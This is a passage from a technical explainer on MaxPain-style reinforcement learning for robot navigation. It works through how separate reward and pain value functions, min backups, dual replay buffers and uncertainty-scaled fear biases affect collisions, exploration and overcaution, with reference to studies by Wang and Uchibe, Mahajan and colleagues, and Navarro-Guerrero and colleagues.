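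- **One move from the wall-side square:** the pain value is −4.5. The reward-seeking policy takes control if 0.99^k is greater than 0.9, which means within 10 moves of the last square before the goal.
- **Two moves from it:** the pain value is −4.05, and the limit is 20 moves.

For each extra move between the agent and the nearest wall, the agent can be roughly ten moves farther from the goal before the pain-avoiding policy takes control. In a maze where every square is close to a wall, that policy would control the agent almost everywhere outside a small region around the goal.

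Wang and Uchibe's robots did better than this and learned to reach the goal. In the three-room maze, they say, the reward-seeking side came to dominate under hard-max weighting. The pain values in their tests were therefore probably much smaller in size than the theoretical limit. A real or simulated robot may need a move between collisions to line itself up. If it can hit the wall only on every second move, the worst total is −0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about −2.6, and the reward-seeking policy takes control beside a wall within 63 moves of the goal. If a collision ended the run, the pain value beside a wall would be only −0.5, and the reward-seeking policy would take control within 229 moves. The pain value function also needs painful experience to reach its limit, and a robot that is avoiding walls gathers less and less of it.

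Even with the same reward, penalty and discount factors, which policy controls the agent in a square next to a wall can depend on what happens after a collision.

### Sizes and differences

Hard-max weighting uses only one of the two policies in each state, so averaging and multiplying the policies give the same result within any one state. It still differs from adding the values, because it compares the sizes of the two state values, while a sum compares the differences between actions.

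Take the same idealised grid, with the robot one move from a wall-side square and five moves short of the last square before the goal. The shortest route goes through the wall-side square. The values are:

| Move | Reward value | Pain value | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, to the wall-side square | 4.755 | −4.500 | 0.255 |
| Stop | 4.707 | −4.050 | 0.657 |
| Back, away from the wall | 4.660 | −3.645 | 1.015 |

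With hard-max weighting, V+ (4.755) exceeds |V−| (4.5), so the reward-seeking policy takes control and the robot drives forward. On the next square, |V−| (5) exceeds V+ (4.80), so the pain-avoiding policy takes control and the robot drives back. If both policies always pick their preferred action, the robot moves between the two squares indefinitely. In practice, randomness in the policies would eventually break the cycle.

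If the reward and pain values are added with equal scales, the robot backs away immediately. Because the discount factor is 0.99, a wasted move reduces the reward only slightly, while a move toward the wall adds considerable pain. The designer would have to make c+ about 9.5 times as large as c− for the robot to prefer going forward.

Adding the reward and pain values works better than hard-max weighting in a corridor one square wide. Every square is beside a wall, so under hard-max weighting the pain-avoiding policy controls the robot throughout. Going forward, going back and stopping all have a pain value of −4.5, so the robot avoids the walls but wanders. When the values are added, the equal pain values cancel out and the reward values determine which of the three actions the robot takes, so it drives straight to the goal without touching anything.

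A large pain value means that the robot could do itself a lot of harm from its current position, but it does not necessarily mean that the pain value function can help it choose between moves. Hard-max weighting treats a large pain value as a sign of both. I think designers should be most wary of this weighting in narrow spaces, where every move has about the same pain value.

 

### Setting the rewards and discounts together

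Hard-max weighting compares a reward value with a pain value, so it works only if the two are on comparable scales. For a goal reward R and a collision penalty of size P, the reward-seeking policy takes control k moves short of the last square before the goal, and d moves from a wall-side square, if

R × γ+^k > P × γ−^d / (1 − γ−)

All four settings appear in this condition, and changing any one of them moves the boundary. The table shows the greatest distance from the last square before the goal at which the reward-seeking policy has control, under the same assumptions as before:

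| Settings | Beside a wall | One move away | Two moves away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the robot tests | never | 10 | 20 |
| Goal reward of 10 | 68 | 79 | 89 |
| Collision penalty of −1 | never | never | never |
| Reward discount of 0.9 | never | 0 | 1 |
| Pain discount of 0.8 | 68 | 91 | 113 |

Doubling the penalty here takes control away from the reward-seeking policy everywhere within six moves of a wall-side square. Lowering the reward discount to 0.9, the value that Wang and Uchibe used for the methods with a single value function, has nearly the same effect. Multiplying R and P by the same number changes nothing, because only their ratio matters.

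The 2021 paper on Deep MaxPain discusses a constraint that links the two discount factors to the reward settings. Its purpose is probably to make the two value functions cover ranges of equal size, since with the numbers used in the robot tests, the largest possible pain value equals the goal reward.

Wang and Uchibe say that softDMP slightly violates the constraint because its objectives include an extra term for randomness. The size of the effect depends on η. With five actions and a pain discount of 0.9, the smoothing can change a pain value by at most 0.0016 when η is −10,000, but by up to 1.6 when η is −10, which is about a third of the whole range and large enough to change which policy has control. Wang and Uchibe also found that the relative performance of the methods was sensitive to such settings, so a designer who moves MaxPain to a new task cannot safely adjust the penalty and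 keep the same discounts.

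## Exploration and early learning

The comparisons above assume that both value functions have finished learning. Suppose instead that the robot from the earlier examples starts training with every value at zero. Both of its policies are then uniformly random, so it soon runs into walls. In a corridor one square wide, two of its five actions (four directions and stop) cause a collision, so it collides 40% of the time. In an empty square room nine squares across, it collides about 9% of the time.

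The pain value function starts learning from the first collision. The reward values stay the same for every move until the robot reaches the goal, so until then only pain can make the robot favour one move over another.

### Before the robot finds the goal

A pain value can never be higher than zero. If the values start at zero, the robot rates every untried action as perfectly safe. Its pain-avoiding policy therefore favours untried actions over actions that lead toward known pain. Researchers call this effect *optimistic initialisation*, and designers often use it to make an agent explore.

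The min backup makes the effect much stronger. As pain spreads back from each wall the robot has hit, the robot rates familiar parts of the maze worse than unfamiliar ones, so it moves toward the unfamiliar parts. With a max backup the pain does not spread, so the robot has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has crossed many times.

This probably explains an odd result from the U-maze run described earlier. Wang and Uchibe report that the robot with the min backup quickly learned to approach the goal in the early episodes, even though it received no reward for getting there, and later settled in safe spots. Once the pain values have spread through the whole maze, the robot has no unfamiliar squares left to draw it into exploring.

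The pain values also protect the robot from its own random moves. Suppose it picks an action at random 20% of the time and otherwise moves away from the wall. Beside a wall, it has a 4% chance of a collision on each move. One square further out, a collision would take two bad random moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.16%. A robot that uses ordinary Q-learning has no incentive to stay further from walls, so it runs the 4% risk more often.

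However, optimism about untried actions is a poor safety policy where a single mistake is serious. If the robot has never driven down a staircase, its pain value for doing so is still zero, the same as for the safest possible action. To prevent the first fall, the designer would have to give that action a higher initial pain value.

### When reward takes over

Reward values spread back from the goal more slowly than the formula for the finished values might suggest. Suppose the robot always approaches the goal along the same route, two moves from the wall-side squares, where the pain values have already settled at −4.05. The goal is worth 5, the reward discount factor is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.5. Under hard-max weighting, the reward-seeking policy takes control of a square when its reward value exceeds 4.05:

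| Square | Takes control after |
| --- | --- |
| Last square before the goal | 3 arrivals |
| One move further back | 6 arrivals |
| Two moves further back | 8 arrivals |
| Three moves further back | 11 arrivals |

The robot has to find the goal largely by chance the first few times. The pain-avoiding policy helps only on the last move. If reaching the goal ends the run, no pain can follow, so that move keeps a pain value of zero. The min backup does not extend this attraction to earlier moves, because it uses the worst action on each square.

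If the robot finds the goal before it has had many collisions, the reward-seeking policy can take over near the goal immediately. The first arrival raises the last square's reward value to 2.5, while a first collision elsewhere lowers a pain value by only 0.25.

Deep learning agents can speed this up with a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that the agent samples at random for training in batches. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent can therefore learn from a single arrival at the goal many times. In the example, five updates from the same arrival would raise the last square's value to 4.84.

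The learning rates also affect the handover. In two of their three simulated mazes in 2024, Wang and Uchibe used a learning rate of 0.025 for reward and 0.001 for pain. If the values were stored in a table, the first arrival at the goal would add 0.125 to a reward value, and the robot would have to hit the same wall about 250 times to build up a pain value of the same size. These numbers do not transfer directly to a neural network, which changes many values at once and reuses its experiences. But the difference in learning rates may be another reason why the reward-seeking policy came to dominate in the robot tests, even though pain avoidance controlled so much of the maze in the idealised calculation.

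The robot tests offer some support for this account of early training. In 2026, Wang and Uchibe observed that softDMP reduced collisions rapidly at the start, and suggested this may be because the pain side initially had more influence on the behaviour policy. Recording which policy controlled each move during training would test this directly.

### Where the remaining randomness comes from

The pain-avoiding policy is random wherever several actions have the same pain value, as they do along a narrow corridor. Softmax action selection adds more randomness. If the mixing weight is fixed, the reward-seeking policy also contributes random moves until it has learned something. The simulated robot in the mazes also starts each run facing a random direction.

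In softDMP, the same parameter η sets both how closely the backup approaches a hard max or min and how random the policies are. At an η of −10,000, a difference of 0.001 between two pain values makes the pain-avoiding policy about 22,000 times as likely to pick the better action. The backup is then nearly a hard min, but the policy loses almost all of its softmax randomness, so exploration depends mainly on ties and on the values changing as the robot learns.

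In klDMP, Wang and Uchibe introduced a separate temperature for the behaviour policy. A high temperature at the start makes the robot's choices nearly uniform, which gives it more varied experience but also makes it hit more walls. The designer can lower the temperature later without changing the rule for learning the values.

### The 2017 experiments

The original evidence that MaxPain makes early learning safer comes from a grid-world and a delayed version of the mountain car task. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour report that MaxPain "substantially improved" early exploration and learning in these tests and led to much safer behaviour. The abstract gives no figures for early damage, learning speed or the number of runs, so it does not show how large the claimed effect is. It also does not define the punishments or the delay.

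Mountain car is a standard test of exploration. A car sits in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal on top of one. At each step the agent can push left, push right or coast. It has to build momentum by driving up the opposite hill first, so it must move away from the goal before it has any evidence that this will help.

The usual reward in mountain car is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, which would not work with MaxPain. With no positive rewards, the reward value function would have nothing to learn. The pain values would be nearly the same everywhere, because the worst plan from almost any position would be to stay in the valley forever. To be useful, MaxPain needs a positive reward at the top and punishments that differ between actions, so how much it helps depends heavily on where the designer puts the punishments.

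Wang and Uchibe report that the 2017 work tested MaxPain with both Q-learning and SARSA. SARSA is probably the harder baseline to beat on safety, because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including its random mistakes. Suppose a route to a goal with a reward of 5 runs beside a wall for six moves, a collision carries a penalty of 5, and a detour that avoids the wall takes two extra moves. With a reward discount factor of 0.99, the detour reduces the value of the goal by at most 0.10.

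If the robot makes 10% of its moves at random, it has a 2% chance of a collision on each move beside the wall. The expected penalty over six moves is about 0.60, so SARSA learns to take the detour. With 1% random moves, the expected penalty falls to 0.06 and SARSA returns to the wall route. Q-learning chooses the wall route in both cases because it values each route as if the robot never moved at random. MaxPain's min backup gives the wall a low pain value at either level of randomness. If MaxPain does better than Q-learning alone, the reason could therefore be Q-learning's lack of caution, which SARSA partly corrects. An advantage over SARSA would be better evidence that a separate worst-case prediction helps.

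### The shortage of painful experience

Success at avoiding pain creates a problem for MaxPain's pain value function. Its min backup evaluates a policy that seeks out pain, but the training data come from a robot that spends its time avoiding pain or heading for the goal. This is an instance of the general dilemma of learning safely when learning inevitably involves mistakes, which Mahajan (2025) describes in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*. Mahajan also finds a trade-off between safety and efficiency in methods that combine several value functions.

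Off-policy learning lets an agent learn about a policy it does not follow, but it still needs examples of the actions that policy would take. If 1% of the experiences in a replay buffer are collisions and the agent trains on random batches of 32, about 72% of the batches will contain no collision. If the buffer has a fixed size, new experiences will also gradually replace the early collisions. A neural network can lose the values it has learned as it trains on other examples, whereas a table would keep them.

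The training data correct underestimates of pain much more reliably than overestimates. If the network stops predicting pain from hitting a wall, the robot will probably hit the wall again and collect a new example. But if the network wrongly predicts great pain from a harmless move, the robot avoids that move and never collects the data that would correct the error.

The min backup makes false alarms worse. Suppose a state has five actions, each with a true pain value of −0.9, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. At least one estimate will be too low 97% of the time, and the min backup will then carry back −1 instead of −0.9. Ordinary Q-learning has the same problem in the other direction, since its max tends to select estimates that are too high.

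Wang and Uchibe compare the shortage to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent has to learn from a fixed set of past experience and cannot try anything new. MaxPain can still gather data, but it tends to gather little of the data that its pain value function needs.

### Two replay buffers

SoftDMP addresses the problem with two replay buffers, one for training each value function. After each move, a classifier sends the experience to the pain buffer with probability

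D = π−(a|s) / (π−(a|s) + π+(a|s))

and otherwise to the reward buffer. Here π− is the pain-seeking policy and π+ the reward-seeking policy. If the pain-seeking policy would take the action with probability 0.6 and the reward-seeking policy with probability 0.2, the experience goes to the pain buffer with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Wang and Uchibe took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which a classifier learns to tell real examples from artificial ones. The best classifier compares how likely each source was to produce an example. For the robot, that likelihood is the probability of taking the action times the probability that the environment then produces the next state. The second probability is the same under both policies, so it cancels, leaving only the two action probabilities. The agent already has these, so the classifier needs no training.

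Return to the wall-side square with three actions and an η of −10. If the reward-seeking policy has no preference yet, the probabilities are:

| Move | Pain-seeking policy | Reward-seeking policy | Sent to pain buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the wall | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Stop | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Move away | 10% | 33% | 23% |

The classifier also tends to keep moves toward a wall, even when they cause no immediate pain. Without these moves, the pain value function could not propagate pain back to squares further away. If the agent sorted its experience only by whether a move hurt, the pain buffer would contain collisions but not the moves that led to them.

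However, the formula does not use the reward. At the start of training, both policies are uniform and D is 0.5 for every move, so the robot's first collision with a wall has an even chance of going to the reward buffer. The pain value function would then never train on it. The first arrival at the goal can likewise go to the pain buffer, where its reward is useless. A high starting temperature in klDMP prolongs this stage because its classifier uses the temperature-adjusted policies.

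### What the sorting changes

In Wang and Uchibe's procedure for klDMP, the agent picks an action from its behaviour policy, carries it out, and only then assigns the result to one of the two buffers. The pain-seeking policy affects how results are sorted but is never used to choose actions, so the buffers do not create any new painful experience.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves, including 20 collisions, 60 approaches to a wall and 920 other moves. The classifier sends them to the pain buffer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. On average, the pain buffer receives 18 collisions, 42 approaches and 184 other moves. Collisions then make up 7.4% of the pain value function's training data instead of 2%, but two of the 20 collisions are left out.

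The pain buffer also fills about a quarter as fast as a single buffer would. If both have the same capacity, a collision stays in the pain buffer about four times as long as it would in the single buffer, which should help to prevent forgetting. Sorting can affect future experience, since better pain values change how the robot behaves. But the robot will then probably have fewer collisions, which makes the shortage of them worse.

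To collect more experience of pain, the designer would have to let the robot follow the pain-seeking policy for some of its moves. This could be acceptable in a simulator, where a collision does no damage, but it would defeat the purpose of the method on a real robot.

### Tests of the buffer designs

Wang and Uchibe compared softDMP with one buffer and with two in three simulated mazes, with five trials for each method in each maze. Two buffers performed better in most cases. In the three-room maze, using two buffers gave shorter routes but more collisions.

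The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the buffers, because Wang and Uchibe reported each design at its best η. This was the same size for both designs in the U-maze (1,000), but it was 100 for two buffers and 10 for one in the T-maze, and 1,000 for two buffers and 10 for one in the three-room maze. Part of the difference in results in the last two mazes could therefore come from how hard the backups were and how random the policies were.

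The learning curve for the three-room maze fits the idea that separate buffers do not end the shortage of useful pain experience. With two buffers, the number of steps to the goal fell more steeply at first than with the other methods, rose again in the middle of training and then settled. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the separate buffer helped the pain value function learn quickly at the start. As the robot began to focus on reaching the goal, it gathered less and less useful experience of pain, and the network may have overfitted to what it had. They attribute the final recovery to the reward side taking control.

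In 2026, Wang and Uchibe tested the designs again in a three-room grid-world of 36 by 19 squares. They compared no buffer, one shared buffer and two separate buffers, using a basic MaxPain agent and the tabular version of klDMP. Agents without a buffer updated their values after every move, while the others collected experience over an episode and then trained on batches. Either kind of buffer made learning more stable, and separate buffers also led to faster learning, shorter routes and fewer collisions.

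The reward values looked much the same with one or two buffers, but the pain values showed a clearer structure around the obstacles with two. A better balance of training examples is a more likely explanation than reduced forgetting, because these agents stored their values in tables rather than in a neural network.

The advantage of separate buffers was largest when the two policies strongly influenced each other's learning. In those settings, agents with no buffer or a shared buffer often took shortcuts with little regard for walls, while agents with separate buffers better balanced taking short routes with avoiding walls. Wang and Uchibe used separate buffers for both softDMP and klDMP in all their 2026 robot simulations, so the 2024 comparison is their only test of one buffer against two on a simulated robot.

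## When the pain function makes the agent too cautious

On an open floor, a robot loses little by keeping away from walls. Elsewhere, avoiding a possible harm can have a price of its own, and the min backup can lead an agent to pay it needlessly. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two actions to choose from:

- Action A costs nothing and leads to a state with two options, one harmless (0) and one very painful (−10).
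- Action B costs −1 immediately, and no pain can follow it.

An agent that chooses well takes A and then the harmless option, and suffers no pain. The max backup ranks the two actions correctly, giving A a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0 and B a value of −1. But the min backup gives A a value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and B a value of −1, so the pain-avoiding policy picks B. The agent then takes a certain loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 10 that it could have avoided on its next move.

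More experience does not correct this, because −9 is the true value of A for an agent that always makes the worst choice afterwards. A reward behind the harmless option helps only if it is large. Under hard-max weighting, the reward value must exceed 9 for the reward-seeking policy to determine the action.

### When the caution is right

B is the better choice if the agent is likely enough to take the painful option by mistake. If it does so with probability ε, the expected pain of A is 0.9 × 10 × ε = 9ε, against 1 for B, so B is better when ε is above 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent that picks at random between the two options on 20% of its moves makes this mistake 10% of the time, just below the threshold. An untrained agent that always picks at random makes it half the time, far above the threshold.

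This applies only to slips in how the agent chooses actions. If a slippery floor causes the slips, the max backup already accounts for them, because both backups average over the random outcomes of each action.

The argument for B weakens quickly when the pain is further off. Suppose the agent would have to choose badly several times in a row to reach the painful option, and any good choice along the way takes it out of danger for good:

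| Bad choices needed after A | Pain value of A | B is better if the agent slips more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −9.00 | 11% of the time |
| 2 | −8.10 | 35% |
| 3 | −7.29 | 52% |
| 5 | −5.90 | 70% |
| 10 | −3.49 | 88% |

The pain-avoiding policy picks B in every row, even when the pain is 21 bad choices away and picking B would be justified only if the agent slipped more than 99% of the time. The discount factor reduces the pain by only 10% for each extra step, but an agent that rarely slips is far less likely to slip twice in a row than once.

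The mixture of max and min backups described earlier would estimate the risk correctly in this example if the min had a weight of ε. β-pessimistic Q-learning uses such a mixture, and *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* notes that researchers have used it to model anxious behaviour. But ε is hard to choose, and it should fall as the agent gets better at its task.

### Settling in a safe square

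In the U-maze run with only punishments, Wang and Uchibe saw the robot settle in two safe squares. The pain values may explain why. In the safest squares of that maze, stopping has a pain value of 0.9 × (−0.81) = −0.729, and so does moving to a neighbouring square that is equally safe. A move toward a wall has a value of −0.81. The pain-avoiding policy therefore gains nothing by leaving the safest squares, and if two of them are next to each other, it rates staying in one and moving between them equally.

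Settling down was a good result here because the goal carried no reward and there was no penalty for taking time. In a task with a real goal, the reward value has to be large enough to make the robot leave the square where it would otherwise settle. With the rewards from the robot tests and hard-max weighting, the earlier idealised calculation gives a limit of 20 moves between such a square and the last square before the goal.

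Too much caution is a bigger problem if the robot has not yet found the goal. Its reward values are still zero, so they cannot outweigh any pain, and if it stays where it is to avoid pain, it gathers no experience that would raise them. Randomness in the policy should eventually move it, but much of its training time could be gone by then. Wang and Uchibe's robots did find the goal in their navigation tests, so this outcome is not inevitable.

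### Softer backups

Softening the min backup with the mellow operator is not enough to make the agent choose A in the two-step choice. The plain mean of the two options after A is −5, which gives A a value of −4.5, still below B's. Every mellow-min gives A a lower value than the mean does. The agent chooses A only if the designer replaces the min with a mellow-max whose η is above about 0.62.

Using the mean amounts to assuming that the agent slips half the time, because half of the options are painful. If the state after A had nine harmless options and one painful one, the mean would be −1 and A would be worth −0.9, just enough to beat B. The effect of softening therefore depends partly on how many harmless options there are. Giving the agent several near-identical ways to avoid the pain would make it bolder, even if it was no less likely to slip.

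Wang and Uchibe found some support for softer operators in their simulated robot mazes. Soft Q-learning (SQL), which has a single value function, avoided collisions very well in the T-maze and the three-room maze when it used the plain mean. They attribute this to the mean being a compromise between the max, which tends to favour the shortest path despite its dangers, and the min, which often favours the safest states too strongly. SoftDMP also generally took shorter paths and had fewer collisions than the original Deep MaxPain.

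However, softDMP may have improved for reasons other than reduced pessimism. The two-buffer version did best with an η of 1,000 in two of the three mazes. At that setting, smoothing can change a pain value by at most about 0.016, while the largest possible pain value in the idealised grid is 5, so the backup was still almost a hard min. A slightly more random policy could explain the improvement just as well, as could better training data in the two-buffer version.

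### Does punishment slow learning?

Punishment can hold an agent back by making it too cautious, but it can also make the task itself harder to learn. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) reports this effect in a simulated arm of the small humanoid robot NAO. The arm had a shoulder joint and an elbow joint, and the agent received a reward for bringing the hand within 10 mm of a target. In some conditions, it also received a punishment when a joint came within 10% of either end of its range, and the punishment grew as the joint neared the limit.

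The agent was an *actor-critic*, in which one neural network (the critic) predicts future reward and another (the actor) chooses movements. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared four versions: reward only, reward with punishment, reward with extra inputs that signalled when a joint was near its limit, and reward with both. They call the extra inputs *nociceptive*, after the nerve endings that detect damage. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies settings and keeps the best, tuned each version separately. They then trained each version's four best settings from 10 random starting points.

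Learning speed was measured by adding up the positioning error over 20 passes through the training set. Punishment raised this total by 44% compared with reward alone. The nociceptive inputs left it almost unchanged, and the inputs and punishment together raised it by 19%. Punishment also made the arm spend more of its training near the joint limits, which it was meant to prevent, and raised a measure of potential damage by about 50% compared with reward alone.

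In a follow-up, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, in *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, tried four shapes of punishment. The binary one applied only at the joint limit itself, and the others grew as the joint approached it:

| Punishment | Total error during learning | Average error after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 m | 39 mm |
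| Binary | 1.43 m | 36 mm |
| Linear | 1.35 m | 33 mm |
| Abrupt exponential | 1.69 m | 36 mm |
| Smooth exponential | 1.99 m | 24 mm |

Learning was slower with every shape of punishment function, so the slowdown was not due to one poor choice. Final errors were slightly lower with punishment than with reward alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The harm occurred mostly during learning, and Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the slower learning may have caused the extra exposure to the joint limits.

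Tamosiunaite, Asfour and Wörgötter reported the opposite in 2009, finding that punishment at the joint limits made a similar reaching task faster to learn. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that this was a "lucky" case, because the experiment used a single pair of start and target positions at a time and no systematic tuning.

### How far this applies to MaxPain

In both NAO experiments, the agent added reward and punishment into one number before learning from it. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues blame this merging for the slow learning. A reward of 100 with a punishment of −90 gives the agent the same number as a reward of 10 with no punishment.

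If they are right, the result supports using two channels, but only indirectly, because they did not test an agent with separate value functions. Their explanation also seems incomplete. The tuned agents used a reward of 10 and a punishment of at most 0.1, so reaching a target at the joint limits would still have earned at least 9.9, which is hard to confuse with a small reward.

MaxPain would not fully solve the merging problem either, because it splits only the total reward for each move. To keep both signals, the designer would have to send them to the agent separately, as in Split Q-learning.

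Balkenius and Winberg provided more direct evidence for two channels in 2008. As Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe the work, a punishment module added to a maze-solving actor-critic learned which actions led to punishment in a particular arrangement of obstacles and suppressed them. With the module, the agent needed fewer steps in total to solve a maze. Because the module ruled out specific actions that had turned out badly, it should be less prone to refuge-seeking than a pain value function that spreads a worst case across the whole maze.

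### An actor-critic for pushing objects

Separate reward and punishment channels can still produce an overcautious agent if the rule for combining them is poor. *Reward-Punishment Actor-Critic Algorithm Applying to Robotic Non-grasping Manipulation* (Kobayashi, Aotani and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem in a task where a robot has to push an object. Pushing requires contact, so a robot that avoids every risky contact will never learn to push. Reward measured progress on the task, and punishment measured the risk of the current state and action.

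The RP-AC algorithm learns one value function for reward and another for punishment. It combines them by bringing the immediate reward and punishment into the *policy gradient*, the calculation that determines how to adjust the policy after each experience. The balance between the two can therefore respond to what is happening to the robot at the time, instead of staying at a fixed ratio. RP-AC also works with continuous actions, such as how far to move a joint, whereas MaxPain chooses from a fixed list.

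According to Aotani's summary of the experiments, a standard actor-critic failed to learn the pushing task because it put too much emphasis on safety, while RP-AC succeeded with the same level of safety. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of the standard actor-critic's caution did not improve safety. But the result comes from one type of task, and RP-AC was compared with a standard actor-critic, not with MaxPain. It does not show whether RP-AC's way of combining the signals would also reduce the excess caution caused by a min backup.

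A later two-channel study, *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (Kobayashi, 2021), replaced the usual discounting with a hyperbolic form, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The method outperformed standard reinforcement learning in simulations, but its performance also depended on how the rewards and punishments were designed.

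### Learning the weight from context

Ananth proposes replacing Deep MaxPain's fixed weighting temperature with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

In principle, such a network could use the information needed for the two-step choice. If an agent had passed the painful option many times without taking it, its recorded slip rate would be well below 0.11, and the network could reduce the weight of pain. It could increase that weight again after a series of mistakes.

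Ananth set out a plan but reported no results. The first tests would compare the new agent with MaxPain and a standard actor-critic in mazes with painful walls, measuring how well each agent avoided the walls and how many episodes learning took to become stable. Later mazes would have changing dangers, such as pits that end the run.

Choosing a signal to train the network is harder. If the network learns to maximise total reward minus total pain, the designer must again choose a fixed weight for pain relative to reward, which a separate pain value function was supposed to make unnecessary. The network would also have to make mistakes to learn which situations require more caution.

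### A fear bias that weakens with uncertainty

Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues tested a more specific rule in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. They propose that fear should have the most influence when outcomes are uncertain, and less once the agent can predict them.

Their agent has an ordinary action-value function that learns from reward and punishment together. A separate fear system learns how much punishment to expect in each state and biases the agent toward moves that withdraw from danger. The parameter ω sets the fear system's share of the influence on each choice. (It runs in the opposite direction to MaxPain's mixing weight w.)

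The agent estimates uncertainty from its prediction errors. Let δ be the difference between the value it expected and the value it then observed. It keeps a running average of the size of these errors, and scales that average to get ω:

Ω ← (1 − b) Ω + b |δ|

ω = min(cΩ, 1)

b sets how quickly the average changes, and c sets how much fear uncertainty produces. If b is 0.2, c is 1 and Ω is 0.6, an error of 0.1 lowers ω from 0.6 to 0.5. After ten errors of that size, ω is about 0.15.

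Mahajan and colleagues tried this in a grid with a goal worth +1 and painful squares worth −0.1. Each move had a 10% chance of going astray. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, counted its total pain and total steps, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

Raising a constant ω as far as 0.5 made the agent more cautious, so it felt less pain but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it stopped heading for the goal and kept wandering. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one at 0.5, and reached the goal in far fewer steps. When the goal moved halfway through training, the flexible agent found it again efficiently, while an agent with a constant ω of 0.5 was slow to adapt.

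Mahajan and colleagues also test a grid that resembles the refuge problem, except that the agent starts in a painful place and can choose to stay still. With a constant fear bias, it tends to stay there, although moving to the goal would end the pain. With a flexible bias, it overcomes the fear and leaves. They offer this as a model of chronic pain, in which fear of movement can prevent people from discovering that movement would help.

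Mahajan and colleagues also used the wall maze from the 2017 MaxPain paper. The best constant ω there differed from the best in their other grids, which suggests that a designer cannot reuse one safe level of caution everywhere. But they also had to tune the flexible rule by searching for suitable settings in each grid, and they claim only that some settings ease the trade-off.

In the simulations, Mahajan and colleagues also trained the fear system's withdrawal moves beforehand, in the same grid and with only punishments. They treat this earlier training as a stand-in for evolution. A robot would have to learn these moves in a simulator or from its own collisions.

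Prediction error also doesn't distinguish an agent's ignorance from randomness in its environment. In the first grid, ω never fell below about 0.42 on average after training, because moves still went astray at random. An agent on a permanently slippery floor would stay cautious even after learning all it could about the floor.

### The test with people

To see whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues ran a virtual reality experiment with 28 healthy adults. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand away. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock.

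For two colours, the correct action avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50% whatever the participant did, and in the second half the correct action avoided the shock 80% of the time. If fear depends on uncertainty, people should be more inclined to withdraw in the first half than in the second, even when touching is correct.

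Participants learned the task, receiving an average of 89 shocks compared with the 120 expected by chance. But the direct measures of behaviour showed neither a statistically significant fear bias in choices or reaction times nor a significant decrease in it.

The support comes from fitting models to the data. Mahajan and colleagues compared them with a score that estimates how well each would predict new data, where lower is better:

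| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from outcomes | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With that preference and a constant fear bias | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With that preference and a flexible fear bias | 7,864 | 12,206 |

A flexible fear bias clearly improved the score, while a constant one barely did. However, uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear bias that faded with practice might fit just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include colours that became less predictable.

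### Using the rule in MaxPain

A designer could make MaxPain's mixing weight depend on uncertainty in the same way, so that pain avoidance has more control early on and less later. In the two-step choice, A would keep its pain value of −9, but that value would have less influence once the agent could predict what would follow it.

When fear fades in Mahajan and colleagues' agent, the ordinary value function still counts punishment, so the agent continues to avoid harms it knows about. MaxPain's reward-seeking policy, however, has learned nothing about pain. If the pain-avoiding policy lost all its influence in a familiar maze, the robot would take the shortest route to the goal and scrape any walls along the way. Perfectly predictable collisions produce no uncertainty, so they would not restore that influence. The designer would have to keep a minimum weight on pain avoidance or hand control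 to a policy that has learned from both reward and pain.

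## Letting the two policies shape each other's learning

In Deep MaxPain and softDMP, pain affects the reward values only indirectly, by changing which moves the robot makes and therefore what it learns from. Wang and Uchibe object to this in their June 2026 paper, partly because reward and punishment systems in the brain seem to influence each other's learning. Their new algorithm, klDMP, uses each policy as a reference for the other and penalises departures from it.

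### Measuring the gap between two policies

The penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For a policy π and a reference ρ in a given state, it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / ρ(a))

The ratio compares how likely the two policies are to take an action. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the actions π takes. It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

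Suppose π goes forward 90% of the time and turns 10%. If the reference does each half the time, KL is 0.37. If the reference goes forward only 0.1% of the time, KL is 5.9, and if it never goes forward, KL is infinite. KL therefore penalizes a policy heavily for doing something its reference almost never does, and much less for leaving out something its reference often does. For example, a policy that always goes forward has a KL of only 0.69 from the fifty-fifty reference.

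SoftDMP already uses a KL penalty, with uniformly random choice as the reference. klDMP instead uses a learned policy that changes during training.

### The two objectives

The reward-seeking policy π+ maximises the discounted sum of

r+ − (1/η+) KL(π ‖ ¬π−)

and the pain-seeking policy π− minimises the discounted sum of

r− + (1/|η−|) KL(π ‖ π+)

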